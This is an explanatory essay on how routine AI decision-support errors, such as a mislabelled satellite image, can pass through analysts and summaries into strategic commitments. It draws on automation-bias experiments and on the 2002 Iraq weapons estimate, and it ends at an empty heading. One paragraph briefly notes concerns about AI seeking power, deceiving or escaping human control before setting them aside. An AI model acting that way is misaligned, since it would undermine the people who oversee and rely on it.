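# How AI Errors Propagate from Routine Operations into Strategic Decisions

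## What does it mean for a routine AI error to reach a strategic decision?

Armed forces, governments and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) for many small judgments, such as what a satellite image shows, which report an analyst should read first, or how likely a shipment is to arrive late. A person usually makes the final decision, and most mistakes at this level do little harm. But some researchers worry that once someone accepts such a mistake, other people will build on it, and it may end up supporting a decision that binds a whole organisation or state and is hard to undo. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from a body concerned with catastrophic risks, includes miscalculation and unintended escalation among the dangers of military AI.

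### An invented example

Suppose an army is watching a disputed border. Its image-recognition software scans the day's satellite pictures and labels a long grain shed beside a road "military vehicle depot", with a confidence score of 71 per cent. An analyst with two hundred images to clear before the end of the shift finds the label plausible and accepts it. That week a staff officer writes a two-page summary for headquarters, listing five signs that the neighbouring state is massing forces. The depot is one of them, but the summary leaves out the confidence score. Another is a rise in lorry traffic "towards the depot". The commander reads the summary, judges the risk too high to ignore and moves a brigade to the border. The neighbour responds by sending troops of its own. Ten days later a second analyst notices combine harvesters outside the shed and reports the mistake. The brigade stays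 anyway, because by then the government has announced the deployment, allies have endorsed it, and there really are foreign troops across the border.

Nobody in this story does anything unusual. The story has five links: acceptance (the analyst passes the label), transmission upward (the label goes into the summary), accumulation (it becomes one sign among several), commitment (the brigade moves) and persistence (the brigade stays after the correction). A routine error can reach a strategic decision only if all five hold, and each depends on a different condition.

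For an AI error to be accepted, the people checking the output must let such errors through often enough to matter. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst might accept a label from software that they would have questioned if it had come from a junior colleague. How often this happens is an empirical question, and some people make the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it came from a machine. Analysts also mislabelled sheds long before they had software, so AI makes the difference only if its errors slip past people more easily than human errors do, are more numerous, or resemble one another more.

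The label then has to be passed on without its uncertainty. If the summary had included the caveat "one image, 71 per cent confidence, not checked on the ground", the commander might have sent a reconnaissance drone before sending a brigade.

How errors accumulate is less obvious. If one of five independent signs is wrong, four good ones remain and the error does little harm. It can do more harm when the signs depend on each other, as when the lorry traffic looked military only because the depot did. Mistakes that share a model, a data source or a premise in this way are correlated errors, and a commander who counts five signs may have only three independent ones.

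The error has to make a difference when the leader commits to a decision. If the commander would have moved the brigade anyway, the error about the depot did not affect the decision. This condition is likely to be the hardest to establish in a real case, because leaders have several reasons for what they do and may not know which one was decisive.

Finally, the correction has to come too late or change too little. If the brigade goes home the day after the harvesters turn up, the army has suffered only expense and embarrassment. Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action because of earlier investments or decisions. It differs from military escalation, which is the growth of a conflict in scope or intensity, though the border story may well contain both. Persistence can also be sensible. With the neighbour's troops now in place, keeping the brigade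 there might be the right response to the situation the error created.

Most errors won't get through every link. Suppose, for illustration, that one error in ten gets through each link. Then one in 100,000 gets through all five, and an army whose software makes 50,000 labelling errors a year should expect one complete chain every two years on average. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes the links are independent. An error that fits what people already expect is more likely to get through every link.

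### Levels of decision and decision-support systems

Western military doctrine sorts decisions into three levels. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine*, leaders at the strategic level set long-term objectives and make military strategy with the rest of government and with allies. Commanders at the operational level plan major operations and divide scarce capabilities among the units below them. The tactical level covers individual actions. *Levels of Failure* (LeFever, 2020), a paper from the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, traces the operational level to a 1982 US Army manual, which introduced it to connect tactical actions with strategic objectives. LeFever thinks the three-level model now connects the two badly because people have stretched it to cover national policy as well. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that the levels blur in practice, and that political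 necessity sometimes leads strategic leaders to bypass the operational level and direct tactical activity themselves.

An operational judgment here means any routine low-level assessment or choice, such as identifying an object or ranking a report. It need not occur at what the military calls the operational level. A strategic commitment is a decision that binds an organisation or state to a course of action and is hard to reverse. Neither the rank of the person deciding nor the scale of the harm determines whether a decision is a strategic commitment. A single strike can kill many people, as the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, did, without being one.

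The software in the border story is a decision-support system, which analyses information and recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees. Developers now train many of them on data instead. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish systems that describe (filtering and flagging information), predict (such as forecasting an enemy's movements) and recommend actions. Labelling a shed is description, which looks like the most basic of these functions and is perhaps for that reason the one people are least inclined to question.

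An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has activated it. US policy defines such weapons mainly by the human operator's role, not by how advanced the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so a landmine can count as one under some definitions. The term has no settled meaning, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* repeatedly points out. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

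The important difference for errors is how they lead to harm. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead to a lethal attack at once, whereas one by a support system does harm only if people act on it. They also note that autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, while support systems contribute at many stages, from drawing up target lists to assessing the results of an attack. The indirect path to harm is often safer for people near the target. However, a weapon's mistake leaves wreckage that somebody will probably investigate, while a support system's mistake may leave only a database entry, which other people can then copy into other documents.

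Wood and colleagues note in a footnote that a system for processing intelligence and a system for nominating targets can make the same mistake, with equal inaccuracy, and that the mistakes differ in seriousness only because of how people use the output. The depot label would have been a minor annoyance in a road map update, since nothing in the label itself was strategic.

### Two neighbouring claims

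The analyst with the grain store had no cue to stop and doubt, because nothing momentous was happening at that desk that afternoon. People often picture a machine error with strategic consequences differently, as a single false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook light reflecting off clouds for an incoming missile, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, declined to trust it. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) uses the episode to show why armed forces need people down the chain of command who are willing to override a machine. Petrov had every reason to stop and doubt, because an alarm like that leads straight to the gravest decision a state can face, and anyone who receives it knows that the next few minutes matter enormously.

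A different concern is that an AI will seek power or escape human control. Erskine and Miller (2026) set this aside at the start of *Computer says, “war”*, their study of AI and decisions to go to war, and call their own concern "more mundane and more immediate". The border story illustrates their concern. Its software has no aims, doesn't deceive or resist anyone, and needn't be very capable, so a test for deceptive or power-seeking behaviour would find nothing wrong with it. Erskine and Miller also argue that a preoccupation with future superintelligence hides the dangers of systems already in use. One can worry about both, and a routine error can reach a strategic decision whether or not they are right about this.

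### Can armed forces keep AI at the tactical level?

Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies, argues that limiting AI to tactical tasks and leaving strategy to people will do little to contain its strategic effects. He uses the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of how commanders think, as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson expects the line between machine prediction and human judgment to blur, mostly for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the software. People under stress rely on machine output, organisations are slow to change and sometimes politicise intelligence, and states push for speed because they fear that a rival will move first. As a result, the machine's predictions shape the decision before a person makes it.

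He borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system has a kind of power over people's thinking if it determines which data they see without disclosing what it has left out. In the border story, the software could have done as much damage by placing the photograph of the harvesters at the bottom of the analyst's queue.

Technology also shortens the distance between the levels. General Charles Krulak coined the phrase "strategic corporal" in the late 1990s for junior leaders whose decisions on the ground can have strategic consequences. Johnson pairs it with the "tactical general", who watches the same live data from far away and is tempted to intervene. He fears that this centralisation will leave lower-ranking officers less able to push back. He also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents, which holds that people have less time to notice trouble and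 recover in tightly coupled systems, where trouble in one part passes quickly to the next.

Johnson's argument is theoretical, and he offers no case in which a tactical AI error reached a strategic decision. In one of his examples, a Patriot missile battery's automated system misidentified a friendly aircraft in 2003, the operators failed to correct it, and an American pilot died. By his account, the consequences remained tactical. He also writes that tactical decisions "invariably have strategic effects", which is too strong, since most patrols and image labels have no effect at higher levels. Some of his claims about the limits of AI describe the narrow systems of 2022 and are now out of date. His point about the handoff still holds because it concerns people and organisations more than machines. A weaker conclusion than his is enough here, namely that confining AI to low-level tasks does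 not by itself confine its errors to low-level decisions.

Commanders want to use AI for higher-level decisions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that their interest in AI decision support is strongest at the operational level, where they must combine a lot of information quickly. Software at that level would have to address questions such as what the enemy will do next. CSET warns that no system can remove the uncertainty from such questions, partly because data about war is scarce and partly because nobody has accurate models of how people will act in war.

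Erskine and Miller start at the other end of the hierarchy, with the leaders who decide whether to go to war. In work going back to *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), they have urged a shift of attention "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room". They see two ways AI could affect the decision directly. Automated defences might start hostilities without anyone ordering them to, or a decision-support system might advise the leaders. They call more direct use "imminent and inevitable" but admit that the idea remains speculative. They say AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about war, through the collection and analysis of intelligence.

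Both accounts involve this indirect route. The commander in the border story never used the software, so a rule against AI in the war-room would have changed nothing. A human formally made the decision at every step. Erskine and Miller make a similar point about nuclear weapons, where governments have promised to keep a human "in the loop". That promise rules out a machine launching weapons on its own authority, but it still allows a leader to rely heavily on AI-generated conclusions that no one in the room can audit.

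They also expect rival agencies to build separate AI systems (the US intelligence community has 18 member organisations), so a leader may receive contradictory assessments. They see this as another problem for the leader, and in a crisis it may be. But contradictions can also help people discover that a supposed depot is actually a grain store, and a single shared system would give them fewer chances to catch such errors.

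Companies and civil ministries have the same structure, though their ranks have different names. Erskine and Miller mention criminal justice, medical diagnosis and aviation as fields where people already rely on AI for support. A manufacturer's forecasting software might read one customer's stockpiling as a lasting rise in demand. The planner accepts the forecast, the quarterly report counts it among several signs of growth, and the board approves a factory. When orders fall back, people argue for finishing the factory because it is already half built. An education ministry could similarly close a school because of a wrong population forecast, then discover the error a year later, after selling the building. These errors don't provoke a military response from a neighbouring country, but a competitor who sees the factory going up may well build one too.

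## How often do people accept wrong AI advice?

The analyst at the border could have rejected the false label but accepted it. Researchers mostly use experiments to measure how often people accept wrong advice, because an experimenter knows the right answer and can choose when the advice will be wrong. In ordinary work, someone would have to check every image again to count the false labels that analysts had accepted.

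### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by shape, and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features hidden. After most answers, a "team member" recommended an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished extensive testing and training or was still in training, and whether its recommendation was right.

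People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. That figure includes changes from wrong to right, and the total includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it does not measure how often people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. People who were better at the task changed their answers less often. With AI advice, those who had got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

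Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with a moderate background in AI are the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their chance of doing so is 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The idea is plausible, but the differences are small and few people scored near the top of the scale. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, and the highest score was 0.86.

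People followed a fully trained human analyst most, but when the adviser was still in training, they were more willing to follow an algorithm.

### West Point cadets

The same task was given to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. It counts wrong changes only in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide.

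The civilians switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 9.0 per cent of these rounds, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. These rates are low partly because the advice was often right. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates are 18.2 per cent for the civilians and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, after adjustment for differences such as age, practice scores and background in AI.

Even these rates understate how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, because they count people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had nothing to change. If two in three civilians started with the right answer, for instance, about 27 per cent of those people gave it up. A false label enters a file whether the analyst abandoned a correct view or independently made the same mistake as the AI, but switching rates include only the first case.

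The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a fully trained adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and her co-authors interpret this as better calibration, meaning that the cadets' trust was closer to what the adviser deserved. They suggest that military education helps, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

There are reasons to doubt that AI education protected the cadets. They were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right against 52 per cent for the civilians. With only two possible answers, 52 per cent is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The gap between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but background in AI did not predict wrong switching in that analysis (though a straight-line adjustment could miss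 the rise and fall that Horowitz and Kahn found). Another difference is that the civilians took the test in 2022, before AI chatbots became common.

The cadets volunteered in exchange for a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They worked under time pressure, but their answers had no consequences and they had not already reviewed hundreds of images that day. The advice was wrong about half the time, a far higher error rate than an army would knowingly accept.

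Neither group followed the algorithm's advice significantly more often than the human analyst's. This experiment therefore gives little evidence that people are more likely to accept an error from an AI than from a colleague. If the same is true in real work, the number of AI errors and their similarity to one another matter more than any extra trust people place in AI.

### Omission, commission and reliable systems

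A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, as the analyst did with the grain shed, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003, one of which Johnson describes, as an example of commission. In some of them, the system could not fire without human approval, and an operator approved an attack on a track that the system had misidentified.

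The aircraft experiments could not measure omissions, because people who received no advice had no second chance to answer. Omissions are also harder to find in real work, since they leave no false label to correct. In the conference presentation *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) warns that when a system flags nothing, reviewers may take that as evidence that nothing is wrong. But the system may simply be unable to detect the problem. On the border, an omission would have the opposite effect to the false depot. The software would miss a real depot, the analyst would never open the picture, and headquarters would leave too few troops in place.

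In a 2016 review cited in the West Point paper, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Checking a very reliable system takes the same effort every time but almost never turns up an error, so people have less and less reason to keep doing it. Success can have the same effect on an organisation. Kahn and colleagues list the Patriot's good record in the 1991 Gulf War among the reasons its operators trusted it too much in 2003.

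However, people can show more automation bias and still accept fewer errors if the system makes fewer. Suppose a system mislabels 100 of 1,000 images and analysts miss ten of those errors. A better system mislabels 20, but the analysts stop paying attention and miss eight. They are four times as likely to miss any given error, but fewer errors get through. Reliable advice can also help without much misuse. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 people each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would fly too close together, some of them with an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. As the title suggests, the aid could improve their accuracy, and they seldom followed its wrong advice.

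### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In the aircraft task, people had to choose between friend and enemy, but a real analyst can usually also mark an object as unidentified. If the analyst at the border had done so, the shed would probably never have reached the commander's list. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI advice affects whether people use this option.

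The experimenters asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, which the experimenters had chosen because it got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

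When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right and people with it got 9.2 per cent. Some people with AI must therefore have given wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right, not just to ones they would have left blank. In the experiment that measured confidence, AI also raised the average from about 30 to 76 on a scale of 100.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. Participants in some conditions earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining. When a reminder of this rule appeared with every question, people with access to AI consulted it less and got more answers right. They also declined more often, but still only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for people who faced the same payments without AI. The payments raised declining by a similar amount in both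 groups, contrary to Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that AI would weaken the effect, so most of the gap remained. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the gap was just as large.

Marcoccia and her co-authors argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that. Someone who has usually found chatbots reliable might reasonably expect one to know the colour of a football shirt. The experiments show that people could not tell when the AI was unreliable, rather than that they noticed and trusted it anyway. For an analyst the difference may not matter much, since the false label goes into the file either way. Marcoccia and her co-authors also leave open whether people would say "I don't know" as rarely if the AI were usually right.

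### When the AI withholds its advice

If wrong advice does harm, a system could abstain (give no advice) when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read the records of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

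Their results also show that wrong advice can worsen the decisions of professionals working in their own field. On diagnoses that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 per cent of the time when working alone and 50 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's predictions, a relative drop of about one fifth.

For another group, the system hid those predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. This recovered part of the lost accuracy. However, these clinicians failed to treat a condition the patient had more often than when they worked without AI, and the effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. Before starting, they had all ticked a box to confirm that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition. Perhaps they still took the missing prediction as a sign that the patient was well,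 which would be the mistake Stein describes. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating these patients may be more dangerous than overtreating them.

When an AI sometimes withholds advice, that can also change how people treat the advice it gives later. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised one group every time but withheld advice from the other on two of the earlier decisions. On the last two decisions, people who rated their own financial skill highly accepted 53.3 per cent of the AI's advice if it had withheld advice earlier, and 38.2 per cent if it had always given advice. For everyone else, the rates were 68.1 and 73.4 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

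Wolczynski and colleagues think confident people tire of weighing advice against their own judgment, and that an occasional break keeps them receptive. The confident group reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. But the researchers estimate that this reduction explains only about two percentage points of the increase in acceptance, which leaves most of it unexplained. All the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. If some had been wrong, the same willingness would presumably have led people to accept more errors.

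### Rejecting correct advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues counted everyone who received correct AI advice and kept their own answer, which apparently includes people who had been right from the start. By this measure, algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from ordinary confidence in a first answer.

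The finance experiment gives better evidence. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at confident people who received advice every time, and only at the questions these people had first got wrong. They accepted the AI's correction 57 per cent of the time early on and 41 per cent later. By the end, they were rejecting more than half of the advice that would have improved their decisions, although the AI had never given them a bad recommendation.

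The usual example of algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice from a machine, is the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, which killed nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a climbing civilian airliner, but the crew reported a descending military one. According to the West Point paper, the crew rejected the system's output. According to the 2024 report on automation bias, which has the same lead author, the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If they never took it in, this was not algorithm aversion, because they can't have distrusted it. The crew may have seen what they expected to see, whatever the source of the information. Their ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, they had warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark,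 the year before.

More human control is not always safer. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots. The navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick when they launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

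### Which errors get through

The rough calculation in the border example assumed that one error in ten got through each link. That rate now looks reasonable for the acceptance of wrong advice. Wrong AI advice changed the answers of about 8 per cent of cadets and 18 per cent of civilians, and lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points. The true rate could be higher where people see the AI's answer before forming their own, as the analyst did when the image arrived already labelled. Everyone in the aircraft task had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

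An average also doesn't show which errors people accept. The aircraft experiments assigned wrong advice at random, so it was unrelated to what anyone hoped or feared. An army expecting an invasion is primed to believe there is a depot near the border, but would probably reject a label that said "cruise ship". The Vincennes case suggests that such expectations matter, but none of these experiments tested that or tracked whether anyone used an error after it was accepted.

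The jump in confidence may be as important as the acceptance rate, because an analyst whose confidence in a label has risen from 30 to 76 out of 100 has little reason to add a note that it needs checking.

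## What happens to doubts as a judgment moves up a hierarchy?

The border analyst saw the depot label with a score of 71 per cent. A staff officer left the score out of the commander's summary because the summary had to fit on two pages and a score means little to a reader who has never used the software. In *Organizations* (1958), a founding work in the study of firms and bureaucracies, James March and Herbert Simon called this habit uncertainty absorption. It occurs when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence.

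The staff at headquarters cannot read everything their scouts and clerks read, so the people closest to the evidence have to interpret it for everyone else. March and Simon therefore did not treat the loss of doubts along the way as a malfunction. But a reader who has only the conclusion cannot check it and has to decide how far to trust the sender. This gives influence to people low in the hierarchy, because others reason from their interpretations as if they were facts. In the border story, some of the uncertainty disappears before any person is involved, when the software turns a photograph into a label and a number.

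### Williamson's model

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson put a formula to a related loss. He wanted to know why firms don't grow without limit. A manager can supervise only so many people, so a bigger firm needs more levels, and Williamson assumed that something goes missing at each one. In his model each manager has s subordinates, the firm has n levels, and a fraction α of each subordinate's work serves the superior's aims. Output is then

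Q = θ(αs)ⁿ⁻¹

where θ is what one worker at the bottom would produce if nothing went missing. With five levels, five subordinates per manager and α at 0.9, the firm employs 625 people at the bottom and gets the useful work of about 410, because 0.9 multiplied by itself four times is roughly 0.66.

Although α measures work, Williamson was thinking of communication. Reports lose some of their content on the way up and orders lose some on the way down, much as stories did when people passed them from one to the next in the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments. The formula shows how a loss that looks tolerable at each level compounds over several.

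It fits doubts less well because it assumes the loss is the same at every level and doesn't depend on content. The commander would have noticed if the staff officer had deleted a third of the words at random, but deleting only the caveats leaves no gaps and probably makes the text read better.

### Three judgments at 80 per cent

Suppose one analyst judges it 80 per cent likely that the shed is a depot. A second analyst takes the depot as given and judges it 80 per cent likely that the lorries are stocking it with ammunition. A third takes the ammunition as given and judges it 80 per cent likely that the neighbour is preparing an attack. The probability that all three judgments are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. The third analyst reports that an attack is "likely". That is an honest account of the analyst's own step, but the commander takes it to mean four chances in five.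 A fourth such step would lower the probability to 41 per cent.

The 51 per cent figure is a minimum, because the neighbour might be preparing an attack even if the shed holds grain. If there is a one in ten chance of that when either of the first two judgments is wrong, the total rises to about 55 per cent, still well below 80. None of the analysts made a mistake. Nobody multiplied the three figures together, because the only person whose job it might have been saw just the last one.

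### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

The best documented case of lost doubts predates modern AI. In September 2002, as Congress prepared to debate war with Iraq, several senators pressed for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Such an estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint written judgment. The officials who manage estimates told Senate investigators that they would ideally have about three months to write one, but this one took less than three weeks. The drafters borrowed language from existing papers to save time, and they skipped peer review and the usual panel of outside experts. A senior official later said that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

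The agencies approved the estimate on 1 October. In it, they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and was developing drones that it probably meant to use for biological attacks. They put the chemical stockpile at up to 500 metric tons. After the invasion, investigators found no substantial chemical stockpile, no biological one and no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991.

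For the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), staff compared the estimate with the intelligence reports underneath it and tried to set aside what had been learned since the war. They found that most of the major judgments either overstated those reports or had no support in them. Analysts had good reason to suspect that Iraq had kept some of its old weapons, since it had lied about them before and could not account for them all. The estimate presented this suspicion as fact, stating that Iraq "has" such weapons. Where it acknowledged gaps, it suggested that Iraq was hiding even more, so a reader who noticed the uncertainty would have been more alarmed.

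The committee uses "layering" to mean building an assessment mainly on earlier assessments, with little new reporting. It accepts layering as a legitimate and often useful technique, provided the new assessment includes the uncertainty of the earlier ones. The estimate sometimes left that uncertainty out. For example, analysts treated the presence of a tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgment was in turn the main basis for the estimate's claim that Iraq had resumed production and had built up as much as 500 tons of chemical agent, much of it within the past year. The estimate did not disclose that the tonnage figure depended on an uncertain interpretation of the truck's presence.

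A "possible" and a "may" are weaker than the 80 per cent of the invented example. If each of those steps was an even bet and the last was 80 per cent likely, the whole chain had one chance in five of being right. (Those numbers are only illustrative, and analysts had other reasons to suspect Iraq of keeping chemical weapons, including its past use of them.)

The agencies' routines made such chains hard to spot. Managers who approved reports often did not read the raw intelligence, and when a senior analyst had written the report, they tended to edit it without questioning its substance. Disagreements could also stay low in the hierarchy for a long time. From the spring of 2001, the agencies argued about whether some aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy were for uranium centrifuges or artillery rockets. The director of central intelligence, who advised the president, told the Senate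 Intelligence Committee that he first heard of the dispute in September 2002, while the estimate was being drafted.

Some doubts did get through. Agencies that disagree with an estimate can add a footnote, and the Air Force used one to say the drones were more likely to have other purposes. The committee thought this footnote reflected the evidence better than the main text.

### What the 2005 commission added

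A commission appointed by President George W. Bush reported on the same failure in 2005. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, describes how analysts began with the reasonable hypothesis that Iraq probably still had hidden weapons, but over the years came, in effect, to demand proof that it did not. By then they were dismissing evidence against the hypothesis. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, even though the tubes matched the dimensions and material of rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

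The commission also read the President's Daily Brief, the short articles that the president receives each morning, which the White House had refused to show the Senate committee. The articles had little space to express doubts, and the headlines had no space for them. Several articles in a row on one subject also looked like growing confirmation, even when every report came from the same source. Correlated errors can go unnoticed in this way.

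Corrections also failed to reach people who needed them. Almost everything the agencies believed about Iraq's mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Serious doubts about him arose after the estimate came out but before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the United Nations. Nobody told Powell, even though he was trying to remove weak material from the speech. The speech also used information from a second informant, whom the agencies had officially discredited almost a year earlier. His report stayed in circulation because the agencies had no common rule requiring anyone to recall a report once its source turned out to be a fabricator. For the border army, the equivalent would be a second analyst correcting the shed's label in the image database while the two-page summary kept circulating unchanged.

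### Did political leaders drop the caveats themselves?

Investigators in both inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had distorted the analysis. The commission relied partly on the analysts, who all said that pressure had never led them to change a judgment. Their statements are some evidence, but people do not always notice what has influenced them, and few would readily admit to changing their work under pressure.

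Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, were less sure. They had compared the estimate with earlier ones, which they considered generally accurate and cautious. Carnegie's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the sudden shift in October 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence on the agencies. A second Carnegie article, *Intelligence Patterns* (2004), separately charges that officials removed caveats and probabilities from their public statements, misrepresenting the threat well beyond the agencies' own errors.

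The Senate committee's two leaders disagreed about what to emphasize. Their statements on the day of the report's release appear in *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq, July 9, 2004* (2004), from the disarmament research group Acronym. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman, stressed what the agencies had told the president and Congress. John D. Rockefeller IV, the Democratic vice chairman, called the report first-rate but incomplete because the committee had put off examining how officials used the intelligence. In his view, officials had described Iraq's weapons in more ominous terms than the analysis supported.

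The committee published that second part in June 2008, with most of its Republican members opposed. It found that officials' statements about an Iraqi nuclear programme generally matched the intelligence agencies' estimates but left out substantial disagreements among the agencies. It also found that the intelligence did not support officials' suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a partnership.

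So both the estimate's drafters and the officials who cited it dropped doubts, in proportions that varied with the subject. An official who announced that Iraq had chemical weapons was repeating the estimate, whose drafters had already removed the doubt. Senior officials had received the dissent about the tubes by October 2002 and still left it out. Better reporting from below might have helped with the chemical weapons, but it could do little about a leader who receives a caveat and chooses not to repeat it.

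### Hill's theory of qualification attrition

Using AI to summarise and combine an organisation's reports adds steps at which a doubt can disappear. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this loss qualification attrition. The term covers the loss of assumptions, uncertainty and dissent, and of information about where a claim came from and what it depends on. In Hill's example, an analyst reports with moderate confidence that Option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a certain supplier remains available. After the report has moved up the hierarchy, the executive reads that analysis has identified Option A as optimal.

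The result is what Hill calls a formation–authorisation gap, the difference between the grounds and uncertainties that matter to whether a commitment is justified and those that the authoriser can see, understand and challenge. Document length is a poor guide to the size of the gap, because a one-page brief can keep the two conditions that matter and a 200-page report can bury them in an appendix. An explainable AI system doesn't close the gap if someone further along deletes the explanation. It may then do more harm than a system that nobody can interpret but whose test results and known limits reach the person who signs.

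Hill argues that the gap can appear even when everyone does competent work. The Option A example doesn't fully support this, since someone turned a conditional claim into an unconditional one, which most editors would call a mistake. The example of the three analysts at 80 per cent illustrates the point better. Hill's idea also overlaps with March and Simon's uncertainty absorption, but they were concerned with evidence in general, while Hill focuses on the details that would change the decision.

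Hill reviews other people's research but reports no study of a real or simulated organisation, so the theory is still untested. To test it, Hill suggests, researchers could compare successive drafts of a recommendation, record which assumptions and doubts each draft keeps, and then ask the person who approved the recommendation to name those assumptions and doubts. They could also give executives the same analysis with and without its qualifications. Hill accepts that the theory adds little to existing work if a larger gap does not lead to worse-founded decisions when the quality of the analysis and people's reliance on it are held equal. Hill also says that AI may add speed and volume to a process that existed before it, and wants researchers to compare AI with ordinary human summarising.

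### Do language models drop caveats?

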